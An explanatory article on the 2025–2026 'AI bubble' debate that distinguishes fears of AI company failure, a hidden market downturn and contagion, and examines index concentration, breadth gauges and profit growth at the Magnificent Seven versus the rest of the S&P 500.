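# The AI bubble debate: failing AI companies, or a wider stock market downturn hidden by AI shares?

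## What people mean by an AI bubble

People who speak of an "AI bubble" usually suspect that investors have pushed the share prices of companies tied to artificial intelligence (AI) well above what those companies' earnings will justify. The phrase spread during 2025, while American technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres. Investors, central bankers and the heads of AI companies have argued about it since, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Some expect AI companies to fall short of the profits they need. Others worry more that the success of AI shares may be hiding trouble at all the other companies.

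Both sides of the debate could find support in the US stock market in early October 2026. On 6 October the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies and the standard measure of US shares, reached a record high. Only 24 of its members reached their own highs for the year that day, according to Marketplace's *The stock market gap between AI and everything else is growing* (2026), and most of the rest had been falling for weeks. Matt Orton, chief market strategist at Raymond James Investment Management, saw a "significant bifurcation" between technology and AI on one side and everything else on the other.

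People who think AI shares are overpriced see the danger in the market's record high itself, while those who think other companies are struggling see a downturn that has already started but doesn't show up in the headline index. These views require different evidence, and most of the confusion in the debate comes from treating them as one.

### Prices, values and indexes

A share's price is what a buyer pays for it today, and a company's market value, or capitalization, is that price multiplied by the number of shares. A share's fundamental value, which is harder to determine, is what it is worth based on the cash investors can expect the company to earn, discounted for time and risk. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $110 that arrives next year is worth $100 now, while $110 that arrives in ten years is worth only about $42. Discounting makes it very hard to value a company whose profits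 lie far in the future, as those of many AI companies do. When interest rates rise, discount rates tend to rise too, so a share can lose value even if nothing about the business has changed.

A bubble is a rise in the prices of a group of shares far above their fundamental value, typically because buyers expect to resell them at a higher price. Nobody can observe fundamental value directly, so until long after the fact, people can disagree in good faith about whether there is a bubble.

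The standard S&P 500 is capitalization-weighted, meaning that each company counts in proportion to its market value. In *How the AI Giants Made the Stock Market Look Weaker*, the economist Sung Won Sohn (2026) calculates that a company worth $3 trillion loses $300 billion when its shares fall 10%, and that ten companies worth $30 billion each would have to double in value to offset the loss. The equal-weighted version of the index puts about 20 cents of every $100 into each member and resets those amounts every quarter, so it tracks the average share. The largest companies can make the standard index look either stronger or weaker than the average share. In October 2026, falling AI shares pulled the standard index down while the equal-weighted one rose.

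Breadth is how widely a market move is spread across individual shares. A rise has good breadth when most shares go up and bad breadth when a few large companies account for most of the gain. A correction is a fall of at least 10% from a recent high, and a bear market is a fall of at least 20%. Both terms describe only prices, so a company's shares can be in a bear market while its profits grow.

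### Three claims under one name

The **firm-failure concern** is that AI companies will not earn enough to justify their spending, debts and share prices. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, asked in November 2025, "Can the 10 AI companies generate enough revenue to justify the capex?" Capex, or capital expenditure, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. Edwards (2025) quoted Sløk in *The stock market is barrelling toward a ‘show me the money’ moment* and gave the figures behind his question. Technology companies in the S&P 500 were spending $400 billion or more a year on AI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and the biggest of the AI companies, had disclosed revenue of $13 billion for 2025. It had perhaps lost $12 billion in a single quarter and had committed to $1.4 trillion of spending.

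That comparison is rough. A data centre earns money over several years, and the cloud companies that build them have many customers besides OpenAI, so one year of the industry's spending need not match one year of one company's sales. OpenAI's revenue has also grown several-fold since then. But the question remains, because spending on this scale pays off only if revenue keeps growing very fast for years.

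Sløk asked whether revenue would be sufficient, which is milder than predicting a bankruptcy. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby has gone further and predicted that OpenAI would run out of money, a claim that is much riskier and much easier to check. He was standing by that prediction in July 2026, according to Pod Street Week, a newsletter that summarises finance podcasts.

The **hidden-downturn concern** is that the shares in an index without links to AI are already weak, and that gains in AI-linked shares conceal this. Scott Brown, founder of the research firm Brown Technical Insights, argued in MarketWatch's *The stock market is anything but normal right now* on 2 October 2026 that technology was holding up while everything else was falling. "It's really masking what is a quite obvious correction," Brown said. This stretched the word a little, since a correction ordinarily means a fall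 of 10% or more. Many members of the S&P 500 had fallen that far, but the equal-weighted index was only about 6% below its recent record.

Jim Paulsen, a veteran investment strategist, had voiced a similar worry in May. Moneywise's *'Most companies are essentially failing'* quoted his doubts about "how sustainable a bull market is where most companies are essentially failing". But the same article reported that AI shares had risen 36.2% on average in the previous two months and the rest of the index had risen 5.3%, so the other companies were lagging behind a boom rather than in a downturn. Paulsen's own conclusion concerned the AI shares, whose daily price movements had stopped tracking those of older industries such as banking and manufacturing. In the past 30 years, such a split had tended to come before a poor stretch for the leading shares.

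Not everyone who notices the split draws a gloomy conclusion from it. The market researcher Jim Bianco, using a classification from J.P. Morgan's Michael Cembalest, counted 41 AI-related companies that made up almost half of the S&P 500's market value. In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, Bianco (2026) wrote that the headline index "conceals two different market experiences". His point was about what people own when they buy the index, and he did not say that the other companies were doing badly.

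The concern about a hidden downturn can also refer to either weak share prices or weak businesses. Analysts told Marketplace that companies outside AI had been catching up until August 2026, when the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh, strongly suggested that interest rates would go up. Shares tied to housing and borrowing then fell. Higher rates can lower a share's value just because investors discount future profits more heavily, even if the business is unaffected. They can also reduce sales, as costly mortgages do for a homebuilder. Only a fall in sales is a downturn in the sense that would matter to the company's workers. Telling the two apart requires looking at profits, because share prices can fall in both cases.

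**Contagion** means that losses in AI-linked shares pull down companies that were sound beforehand. The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, is the most prominent institution to have raised the possibility. In October 2025 its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, judged that "the risk of a sharp market correction has increased", and that such a shock "could have a material impact on the UK". City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on ‘high risk’ AI bubble* presented this as a warning that a crash in American technology giants could cause trouble overseas. That reading is fair but narrow, because the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025) lists geopolitical tension, the fragmentation of trade and pressure on government debt in the same passage.

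Edwards uses an upside-down pyramid to describe how contagion might work. Most of the world's assets are at the wide top, and American shares make up much of them. The Magnificent Seven technology companies (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla) drive the performance of those shares. They also fund the ten or so AI companies, most of them unprofitable, on which the pyramid balances. The seven had supplied roughly 75% of the S&P 500's gains since October 2022.

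Some predictions of widespread losses do not involve contagion, though. Lisa Shalett, chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, told clients in 2025 that the damage would reach beyond companies with a direct stake in AI. She argued that low interest rates, government deficits and globalization had lifted American shares in general since 2008, and that these supports would fade over the next five to ten years. AI shares and other shares would then fall together because they had lost the same supports, not because one group had dragged down the other.

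### How the worry spread

Doubts about the price of AI shares had already led to a sharp fall before "bubble" became a common word. In late January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed a chatbot that matched models that cost far more to build, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about $600 billion of market value in one day. It regained part of that the next day.

In July, Fortune (2025) reported that Sløk considered the S&P 500 "extremely concentrated" and thought it was time to question which AI companies deserved investors' money. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had set off a fall in technology shares in August by using the word "bubble" in answer to a reporter. By October, Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, was also speaking of an "industrial bubble".

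Neither Bezos nor Altman predicted that AI would come to nothing. Bezos insisted that the investment would prove worthwhile, and Altman warned that "some investors are likely to lose a lot of money". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, denied that there was a bubble at all. All three run or founded companies with a large stake in the answer, so their opinions are better evidence of how widely the worry had spread than of whether it was justified.

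The Bank of England published its warning on 8 October 2025. Reuters' *Markets face 'sharp correction' if mood sours on AI or Fed freedom* (2025) highlighted the Bank's point that, on some measures, American shares were priced much as they had been near the peak of the dotcom bubble, the boom in internet shares that ended in 2000. Talk of a bubble was by then so common that the press was covering the talk itself. The Week's *AI*, a round-up of press opinion from that month, included the line "Right now, people are shouting about an AI bubble".

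Almost all of this concerned AI companies and how their fall might affect everyone else. The concern that AI shares were hiding a wider market downturn became prominent later, in statements by Paulsen and Brown in 2026. An early hint appeared in November 2025, when Edwards observed that high hopes for AI had helped investors ignore a steady flow of troubling economic indicators.

### What each claim predicts

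The claims concern different companies at different times, so they lead to different expectations. In the table, "a fall" means a large fall in AI-linked shares.

| | Firm-failure concern | Hidden-downturn concern | Contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits outside AI before a fall | No prediction; they may be healthy | Weak or shrinking | Healthy |
| Share prices outside AI before a fall | No prediction | Already falling | Steady or rising |
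| Share prices outside AI during a fall | Little change, unless contagion sets in too | Still weak, but with no new plunge required | A drop that follows the drop in AI-linked shares |
| Bankruptcies | AI companies, and the suppliers and lenders that depend on them | Companies outside AI, perhaps before AI-linked shares fall at all | Companies outside AI that were sound until AI-linked shares fell |

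The profits of companies outside AI before a fall are the clearest way to distinguish a hidden downturn from contagion, because a hidden downturn requires poor profits and contagion requires good ones. Bankruptcies are the last evidence to appear, because a company with poor profits can survive on savings and credit for a long time.

If AI-linked shares fall while the rest of the market rises, contagion has not happened, at least not yet, and there is little sign of a wider downturn hidden by AI shares. Something like this happened in the autumn of 2026. *Bump, Bust, or New Leadership?* (Paulsen, 2026) notes that AI shares fell steeply over a month in which shares outside technology and communications rose, though a month is a short test. The fall in AI shares was one of two outcomes that Jonathan Krinsky, a strategist at the brokerage BTIG, described to MarketWatch at the start of October.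 He said the gap between the standard index and the equal-weighted one would narrow whichever way the market went, because either the laggards would catch up or the leaders would come down.

The three claims can also be true together. For example, high interest rates might already have hurt homebuilders when a data-centre company fails to repay its loans, and its lenders, short of money, might then cut off credit to a healthy manufacturer. The homebuilders would be an example of the hidden downturn, the data-centre company of AI company failure, and the manufacturer of contagion. A single company can't be an example of both the hidden downturn and contagion, because it was either already weak or sound, but a market of 500 companies can include both kinds.

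An AI company's shares can collapse without the company failing. Suppose a company earns $5 a share and investors pay $200 for each share because they expect its profits to multiply. If they come to expect slow growth and will pay only $100, the share price halves while the company still earns $5 a share. Oracle, a large software and cloud company, stayed in business after its shares fell 44% from their September high by mid-December 2025, a fall reported in *Global selloff in stocks signals AI bubble may be ending* (Edwards, 2025).

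A company fails when it cannot pay what it owes and nobody will give it more money. A fall in the share price of a company with large profits mostly hurts its shareholders, but it is far more dangerous for a company that pays its bills with investors' money, because the loss of confidence that lowers the share price can also stop the funding. If a company with no listed shares, as OpenAI was in November 2025, ran out of money, it would affect the S&P 500 only through the losses of listed companies that had invested in it or were counting on its orders.

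## How a few AI companies come to move the whole index

In October 2026, the 41 AI-linked companies on Bianco's list made up 48.68% of the S&P 500's market value. About $48.70 of every $100 that investors held in funds tracking the index was therefore in those companies' shares.

Suppose the AI-linked companies are worth A dollars in total and the rest of the market B dollars. The index gains whatever A gains plus whatever B gains, and dividing that sum by A + B turns it into a percentage:

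index return = w × return of AI-linked shares + (1 − w) × return of the rest

Here w is A / (A + B), the AI-linked share of the index at the start of the period. The equation follows from the definition of a capitalization-weighted index, so it holds whether or not there is a bubble.

If the rest of the market falls 6%, the $51.30 invested there loses $3.08. A 6.3% gain on the $48.70 in AI-linked shares makes up for that and leaves the index flat. A 6% fall is realistic, since the equal-weighted index had lost about that much by early October, though it includes AI-linked companies too. If AI-linked shares instead fall 30% and the rest of the market stays flat, the index loses about 14.6%, which is a correction.

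These effects used to be much smaller. Goldman Sachs put the AI-linked share of the S&P 500 at roughly 25% when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and close to 45% in April 2026, according to investingLive's *AI stocks near 45% of S&P 500 weight, Goldman flags rising concentration* (2026). At 25%, AI-linked shares would have had to rise 18% to offset a 6% fall in the rest of the index, and a 30% fall in them would have lowered the index by only 7.5%.

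The same identity can be used to estimate how much AI shares gained. In February 2026, Goldman Sachs and S&P Dow Jones Indices launched a version of the S&P 500 without AI companies. Axios' *Goldman Sachs launches AI-free index* (2026) reported that this version had gained 32% in three years, while the full index gained 76%. AI companies made up about 45% of the full index at the end of that period. If the list of companies had stayed the same throughout, AI-linked shares must have started at about 27% of the index and roughly tripled in value. The other shares gained almost 10% a year, which is slow only compared with the AI shares.

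A company's contribution to the index's return is its weight multiplied by its own return. *The 15 Stocks Driving the S&P 500's Gain in 2026* (2026) credits Alphabet with 1.27 percentage points of a 5.7% rise in the index. A company with a weight of 6.35%, about what Alphabet had in April, adds that much by rising 20%, while a company with the average weight of 0.2% would have to rise 635%.

Scott Chronert, US equity strategist at Citi, argued in BNN Bloomberg's *Market Outlook* (2026) that the growing weight of technology has also weakened the link between the index and the economy. Growth stocks, the shares of companies that investors expect to expand quickly, make up more than half of the index, up from less than 20% about 30 years ago. Cyclical companies, whose sales rise and fall with the economy, now make up a smaller share, so a slump in housing or manufacturing affects the index less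 than it used to.

### Which companies count as AI companies

The value of w depends on which companies are counted as AI companies. Bianco's list has 29 direct AI companies, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. It is based on a J.P. Morgan list, which had 42 companies when Cembalest (2026) published it in *Smothering Heights*, with 28 direct AI companies, eight utilities and six equipment makers. The direct AI companies included Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, but also Apple, Tesla, Uber and the computer maker HP. The utilities included the electricity suppliers Vistra and Constellation, and the equipment makers included Eaton and GE Vernova.

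Apple and Tesla are the hardest to classify, since Apple mostly sells phones and Tesla mostly sells cars. The statisticians Sarkar and Wells (2026) include both in the sample of twelve AI-exposed companies in *Is There an AI Bubble?*. They argue that Apple's value partly reflects hopes for AI in its products, and that beliefs about self-driving cars and robots have repeatedly shaped Tesla's value. That is a reason to expect their shares to react to news about AI, whether or not the companies earn much from it.

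Apple made up 6.22% of the index in April 2026 and Tesla 2.17%, according to Stocktwits' *AI Trade Risk*. All eight utilities together came to only about 1% of the index, a figure calculated from Cembalest's data on each group's return since November 2022 and its share of the index's gain.

Other lists give different figures. The broker-comparison site BestBrokers counted every company with a material role in the AI economy. It found 218, which made up 62.04% of the index in July 2026, according to Compare the Cloud's *S&P 500 analysis*.

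| List | AI-linked share (w) | Rise in AI-linked shares that offsets a 6% fall in the rest | Index loss if AI-linked shares fall 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianco's 41 companies, October 2026 | 48.7% | 6.3% | 14.6% |
| Bianco's list without the eight utilities | about 47.8% | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| Bianco's list without Tesla | about 46.5% | 6.9% | 14.0% |
| Bianco's list without Apple | about 42.5% | 8.1% | 12.7% |
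| Bianco's list without Apple, Tesla and the utilities | about 39.4% | 9.2% | 11.8% |
| Goldman Sachs' list, April 2026 | about 45% | 7.3% | 13.5% |
| BestBrokers' 218 companies, July 2026 | 62.0% | 3.7% | 18.6% |

The rows without Apple or Tesla are approximate. They come from subtracting April weights from an October total, on the assumption that Bianco counted both companies, as Cembalest did.

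Moving Apple between the AI group and the rest of the market doesn't change the index's return, but it changes how healthy the rest looks. If Apple were counted in the rest, it would make up about 11% of that group, so a 10% rise in Apple alone would lift the group by about 1.1 percentage points. Anyone who claims that "everything except AI" is rising or falling should say which group includes Apple.

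Measured with lists like Cembalest's, w changed little in the year before Bianco's count. In November 2025, MacroBusiness' *Stocks blow off the froth* reproduced a figure of 48% from J.P. Morgan and Bianco. A month later, Cembalest put the 28 direct AI companies alone at 50%.

Many analysts avoid choosing a list by measuring the ten largest companies' combined share of the index's value, but their figures still differ. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain*, put it at 41% in May 2026. For July, Greenberg (2026), in *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?*, gave a record 43%, while Chase's *Economic outlook* gave roughly 38%.

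Part of such gaps can come from how shares are counted. Alphabet has two classes of listed shares, which the index treats as separate entries. The ten largest entries in Stocktwits' table therefore belong to only nine companies, and together make up 38.6% of the index. One of the nine is the retailer Walmart, so the top-ten share measures how much the index depends on its biggest companies, rather than on AI.

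### Why the index can stay calm while its shares swing

The usual measure of how much a price swings is the standard deviation of its returns, which is the square root of their variance. Call the standard deviation a for AI-linked shares and r for the rest, and let ρ be the correlation between the two groups. Correlation runs from 1, when they move in perfect step, to −1, when they move in exactly opposite directions. Then:

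index variance = w²a² + (1 − w)²r² + 2w(1 − w)ρar

The last term depends on how closely the two groups move together. In a made-up example, AI-linked shares have a standard deviation of 30% a year, the rest have one of 15%, and w is 48.7%. If the correlation is 0.8, the index has a standard deviation of 21.3%. With zero correlation, that drops to 16.5%. At −0.2 it is 15.1%, about the same as for the other shares alone, even though AI-linked shares make up almost half the index.

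Bianco found that the correlation between the two groups of shares over rolling six-month periods had turned slightly negative in the past year. A steady index was therefore weak evidence that the shares in it were steady. But a negative correlation doesn't show a downturn, because it only measures how the groups move around their own averages. Both can rise over the year while their good and bad weeks fall at different times.

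The index's low volatility also depends on the two groups continuing to move separately. If the correlation in the example rose from −0.2 to 0.8, the index would become about 40% more volatile even if neither group did. Contagion would raise the correlation because falls in AI-linked shares would coincide with falls elsewhere.

Gains and losses within the AI group offset each other less. Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* concludes that it has not. The winners from AI now include industrial companies and utilities as well as chipmakers, but many of them depend on spending by the same five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), so owning all of them adds little diversification. Cambridge Associates makes a partial exception for makers of grid equipment and some utilities, which have many customers outside AI.

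Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, said in the Goldman Sachs podcast *Should investors worry about market concentration?*, recorded in December 2024, that many of the Magnificent Seven are well diversified internally, with businesses in cloud storage, online shopping and streaming. Lamont also pointed to the telephone company AT&T, which the US government broke up in 1984. The breakup replaced one giant share with several smaller ones and reduced measured concentration, but Lamont doubted that it made the market any safer.

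The AT&T example is a good argument against measuring risk by the number of companies. It does less to settle the worry about AI, which is that one cause could lower several companies' shares at once. Amazon sells many different things, but if investors buy its shares mainly because of AI, they can still fall with Nvidia's.

### How today compares with earlier peaks

Bank of America charts the groups that have dominated the market in the past, and Goelzer's *Weekly Market Update* (2026) lists their peak shares. Railways reached about 63% of the market in the late 1800s. The Nifty Fifty, a set of popular growth companies, reached about 40% in the early 1970s, and technology, media and telecoms reached about 41% in the late 1990s. Bianco redrew the chart with the 41 AI-linked companies and found that only railways had reached a higher share.

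That ranking depends on counting Apple and Tesla as AI-linked. Without them, the AI-linked share drops to about 40%, roughly level with the Nifty Fifty and the dotcom boom. The groups are also defined differently, since railways are an industry, the Nifty Fifty were a list of investors' favourite stocks, and AI is a theme that cuts across industries. The chart's figure for Japan, about 44% in the late 1980s, is a share of a world index, not of the American market. The S&P 500 only took its present form in 1957, so the railway figure has to come from reconstructed data on a much smaller stock market.

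The share of the ten largest companies is easier to compare over time. *Stock Market Concentration* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2024) measures it for the whole US market, which is broader than the S&P 500. The paper cites estimates of 38% in 1900 and an average of 32.9% in the 1930s. Its own figures are 30% in 1963, 12% in 1993 and 27% at the end of 2023. According to Zawya, the share had reached 33.8% by September 2025, above the 1963 peak but still below the 1900 level.

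The ten largest companies recently made up about 40% of the S&P 500. Goldman Sachs puts their share at 27% at the dotcom peak in 2000. Comparing the recent 40% with the 30% of 1963 exaggerates the change, because the 1963 figure is a share of the whole market. The same ten companies always make up a larger share of the S&P 500, which leaves out thousands of smaller companies.

Big companies have long held much of the market's value. *A Cap-Axis Integral Diagnostic of Factor Models* (2026) sorts US shares into ten size groups, using the New York Stock Exchange to set the boundaries. From 1967 to 2024, the group of the largest companies held 60.3% of the market's value on average, and the five biggest companies alone held 20.3%. Mauboussin and Callahan found that this concentration rose faster in the decade to 2023 than at any other time since 1950.

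### Does concentration lead to lower returns?

In October 2024 strategists at Goldman Sachs forecast unusually low returns for the S&P 500 over the next ten years, largely because the index was so concentrated. According to Fortune (2024), they reasoned that when the largest companies' sales growth and profitability slow, so do the index's earnings and returns. David Kostin, then the bank's chief US equity strategist, said on the podcast with Lamont that the S&P 500 had typically returned about 11% a year over ten-year periods. He said a model based on share valuations, interest rates, profitability and economic growth forecast about 7% a year for the next ten, and adding concentration to the model cut that to about 3%.

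Kostin argued that concentration should matter because an index that depends on a few companies is likely to swing more, and investors were not getting a low price in return for that risk. The leading companies' shares cost 31 times their annual earnings, an earnings yield of about 3.2%, while ten-year US government bonds paid about 4.2%. Investors were counting on these companies to grow by 20% a year, and almost no company has kept that up for a decade.

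Lamont replied that expensive shares do badly whether there are ten of them or a thousand. The market of 1999 was concentrated, but it fell because it was overpriced. Lamont thought the market of the 1950s, which was also concentrated, had probably been safer than today's. Much of Kostin's own explanation is about high prices, which supports Lamont's argument. Kostin's answer is that concentration improved the model's forecasts even though the model already included valuation. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a century of data contains only ten separate decades. Both men expected lower returns over the next ten years than over the previous ten, and disagreed mainly about the cause.

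The forecast has started poorly. Cembalest reported that the S&P 500 gained about 18% in 2025, so returns would have to average only about 1.5% a year over the following nine years for the ten-year average to be 3%. That could still happen. Kostin also advised investors to switch to an equal-weighted fund if they would owe no tax on the switch, but according to *Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets* (2026), equal-weighted portfolios tend to lag while concentration is rising.

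Ben Carlson, a wealth manager and investing blogger, is much less worried. *It's a Concentrated World* (Carlson, 2026) relies partly on Mauboussin and Callahan's finding that the S&P 500 does better than average while concentration is rising. The index returned 23.5% a year from 1994 through 1999, compared with 11.4% a year since 1950. But the same research found below-average returns while concentration was falling, including 3.6% a year from 2000 to 2013. Investors can't tell at the time whether concentration has peaked, so this pattern is little comfort to someone buying today.

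Carlson's better argument is that the big companies' earnings justify their weight in the index. The ten largest had almost 40% of the index's value and almost 40% of its earnings. Lichtenberg's figures from May support this less well, with the ten largest at 41% of the value and 34% of the profits. On those figures, investors were paying about 35% more for a dollar of profit at the ten largest companies than at the others. A likely reason for the difference between the two sets of figures is that some analysts count past profits and others count forecasts. J.P. Morgan's chart of the top ten, for instance, uses profits forecast for the next twelve months.

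Mauboussin and Callahan estimated economic profit, which is what a company earns beyond the cost of the capital it uses. In 2023 the ten largest companies had 27% of the market's value and 69% of its economic profit. The 69% is high partly because companies that earn less than their cost of capital count as negative and shrink the total, but the leaders were still exceptionally profitable. Mauboussin and Callahan also asked whether the market had been too little concentrated before. If investors in 2013 had foreseen the next ten years, the top ten would have had about 18% of the market's value instead of 14%. This assumes that prices in 2023 were right, which people who see a bubble dispute.

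Concentration in the United States is also low by international standards. *Semiquincententacles* (Cembalest, 2026) compared roughly fifty national markets, and only Japan and India had a smaller share of their value in their ten largest companies than the United States. Carlson notes that the ten largest companies make up around 80% of South Korea's market, and two of them make up almost half. Some of this difference is to be expected, because small countries have fewer large companies to list. The comparison with South Korea also offers little reassurance about AI, since its two largest companies, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, both sell memory chips for AI systems.

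Investors in Seoul can avoid most of the risk of their local market by buying a world fund, but this works less well for Americans. According to Cambridge Associates, US shares make up about 64% of a standard world index, and the ten largest US companies alone make up about a quarter of it.

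## How healthy the other companies are

AI-linked shares make up enough of the S&P 500 to hide a fall in the rest of the index. But the concern about a hidden downturn is right only if the other companies are in trouble. In the weeks before the index peaked on 6 October 2026, most of their shares were falling, but most of the evidence on their profits was good.

### Share prices before the October peak

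The Invesco S&P 500 Equal Weight ETF tracks the equal-weighted index, the simplest gauge of the average share. On 2 October MarketWatch reported that the fund was heading for its seventh weekly loss in a row, which would match its longest losing run since May 2022, when shares were in a bear market. An eighth would have been a record in data going back to 2003. But the index was only about 6% below its high, so the fund's weekly losses had averaged less than 1%.

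Around the end of September, roughly 80% of the shares in the S&P 500 were below their 50-day moving average and about 60% were below their 200-day average. A share's 50-day average is its average closing price over the last 50 trading days, or about ten weeks, and its 200-day average covers about nine and a half months. A share below its 50-day average has usually been falling lately, and one below its 200-day average has usually been weak for longer.

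The first figure had last been that high in March 2026, during the conflict with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The second had last been that high in April 2025, when new American tariffs frightened investors. Both times the S&P 500 was well below its record, but this time it was close to its record. That contrast is the best evidence in share prices for a hidden downturn. However, the gauge counts a share 1% below its average the same as one 30% below, so it measures how many shares were below their average, not how far they had fallen.

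The New York Stock Exchange's advance-decline line was trending lower in September. The line is a running total of the number of shares that rise each day minus the number that fall. If 1,200 shares rise and 1,600 fall, it drops by 400, regardless of the companies' sizes. By 30 September, the exchange had also gone 23 trading days in a row with more shares at their lowest price in 52 weeks than at their highest, the longest such run since October 2023.

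The Magnificent Seven all trade on Nasdaq, not the New York Stock Exchange, so their gains can't distort either gauge. But the New York exchange lists many small-company shares and bond funds, which tend to fall when interest rates rise, and this alone can make its figures look worse than the S&P 500's.

Technology was the only one of the S&P 500's 11 sectors to rise in September. This doesn't mean that only AI shares rose, because the official sectors don't separate AI companies from others. Meta, for example, counts as a communications company, and its strong gains helped to hold up the index.

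Scott Brown called all this a correction that technology was "masking" and warned of a big problem for investors who owned "anything besides a few select tech names". Jonathan Krinsky agreed that breadth was bad and said it could get worse. But he linked it to rising yields on government bonds and expected small companies' shares to rally sharply if yields suddenly fell. He also thought the gap between the standard and equal-weighted indexes was more likely to close through a fall in the standard index than through a recovery in the average share. That could happen whether or not the average company was in trouble.

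### Profits over the same period

To measure profit growth, analysts add up the profits of a group of companies for one quarter and compare the total with the same quarter a year earlier. The financial data firm FactSet does this separately for the Magnificent Seven and the S&P 493.

| Quarter | Profit growth, Magnificent Seven | Profit growth, S&P 493 |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 26.6% | 8.2% |
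| Third quarter of 2025 | 18.4% | 11.9% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 27.2% | 9.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 63.2% | 17.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 118.5% | 31.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 (as of 30 October) | 29% | 33.6% |

In 2025 there was a wide gap in earnings growth between the Seven and the rest of the S&P 500. The Seven's earnings grew 27.7% in the first quarter, according to FactSet's senior earnings analyst, Butters (2025), in *“Magnificent 7” Companies Reported Earnings Growth Above 25% for Q1*. The S&P 493's grew only 8.2% in the second quarter, according to the investment site Money and Markets. Their growth rose to 11.9% in the third quarter, only the second time in three years that it had reached 10%, according to Butters (2025) in *“Magnificent 7” Companies Reported Lowest Earnings Growth Since Q1 2023*. It slipped back to 9.8% in the fourth, according to FactSet. These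 companies lagged behind a boom, but their profits still grew at a respectable 8% to 12% a year.

Profit growth sped up in both groups in 2026, but the Seven's figures for the first half of the year are misleading. American accounting rules require companies to count a rise in the value of many investments as profit, even if they haven't sold them. Alphabet and Amazon own parts of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, whose value was rising sharply. Butters (2026), in *“Mag 7” and Other 493 S&P 500 Companies Are Reporting Highest Earnings*, listed a first-quarter gain of $37.7 billion at Alphabet, mostly from its stakes in unlisted companies, and one of $16.8 billion at Amazon from Anthropic. Meta also received a tax benefit of about $8 billion. Dhillon (2026), of the data firm LSEG, calculated in *Magnificent-7 Earnings Preview (26Q2)* that without the gains on Anthropic, profits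 across the whole S&P 500 would have grown 22.3% instead of 29.4%.

Investments and other side income distorted the second quarter even more, adding $98 billion to Alphabet's profit before tax and $53.4 billion to Amazon's. Butters (2026), in *“Mag 7” Companies Reported Earnings Growth Above 100% Boosted by Investment Gains*, found that earnings growth for the Seven dropped from 118.5% to 43.2% without these two companies. That was still faster than the 31.8% at the S&P 493, but by much less than the 118.5% figure suggested.

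Much of the remaining lead came from Nvidia. Analysts expected the other six companies' profits, taken together, to grow more slowly than those of the S&P 493 in both the first and second quarters. *Excluding NVIDIA, “Mag 7” Companies Expected to Report Lower Earnings Growth Than Other 493* (Butters, 2026) reports that in April analysts expected first-quarter profits to grow 22.8% for the Seven, 6.4% for the Seven without Nvidia and 10.1% for the S&P 493. Dhillon's second-quarter figures, published in July, show the same pattern: 32.2% for the Seven, 14.8% without Nvidia and 24.2% for the S&P 493.

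In the third quarter, the S&P 493's earnings growth overtook the Seven's for the first time since 2022. Laidley (2026), in *Third-Quarter Earnings Are Going Well—Unless You’re Big Tech*, reported the 33.6% and 29% in the table when only Nvidia among the Seven had yet to publish its results. One-off items affected the Seven's figure in both directions and roughly cancelled out. Alphabet's share portfolio lost nearly $9 billion and Meta took a $10 billion legal charge, which lowered the figure, but a tax charge of almost $16 billion at Meta a year earlier raised it by reducing the earnings used for comparison.

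Nvidia then reported that its revenue had risen 103%. Analysts had expected its profit per share to rise about 90%. If profit instead rose as fast as revenue, the Magnificent Seven's profit growth would be two or three percentage points higher, because Nvidia had earned roughly a fifth of the group's profit a year earlier. Profit growth at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 would still be slightly higher.

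The growth was also spread across industries. *Why strong headline earnings growth needs a closer look* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in mid-October, ten of the index's 11 sectors were reporting or expecting higher third-quarter profits than a year earlier. Ten of the 11 had also failed to rise in the stock market in September, so in most sectors profits were growing while share prices were not.

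### How much of that profit comes from AI spending

The S&P 493 leaves out the Magnificent Seven but includes many other AI-linked companies. Micron and Sandisk make memory chips, Broadcom makes AI chips, and GE Vernova makes turbines and grid equipment. Strong profits at these companies are poor evidence that businesses outside AI are healthy.

Micron has by far the largest effect. Data centres need so much memory that supply has run short and prices have soared. Micron's profit rose more than 1,000% in the quarter that ended in August, according to MarketWatch's *These surprising stocks could be some of the biggest drivers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Micron and Nvidia Lead Nearly 35% of S&P 500 Earnings Growth Forecast* (2026) reported that LSEG expected third-quarter S&P 500 profits to grow 30.7%, with Micron alone contributing 5.79 percentage points, almost a fifth of the growth.

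Micron affects profit growth in the S&P 493 more than in the whole index, because those 493 companies earn only about three quarters of the index's profits. In October, FactSet forecast that their profits would grow 27.7% in the third quarter, a figure Nordqvist also gives. Without Micron, the forecast falls to about 20%.

In a Wall Street Journal analysis reported by 정 (2026) in *美 S&P500 기업 3분기 순이익 전년보다 30% 증가 전망*, ten companies, including Nvidia, Micron, Broadcom and Meta, accounted for two thirds of the S&P 500's expected growth in third-quarter profits. Profits at the other companies in the index were expected to grow about 10%, close to the S&P 493's growth in 2025. For most of the index, 2026 therefore looks more like an ordinary good year than a boom.

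Exxon Mobil and Chevron, two of the ten, owed their growth to the higher oil price caused by the war with Iran, not to AI. Part of their profit comes from other companies, which have to pay more for fuel.

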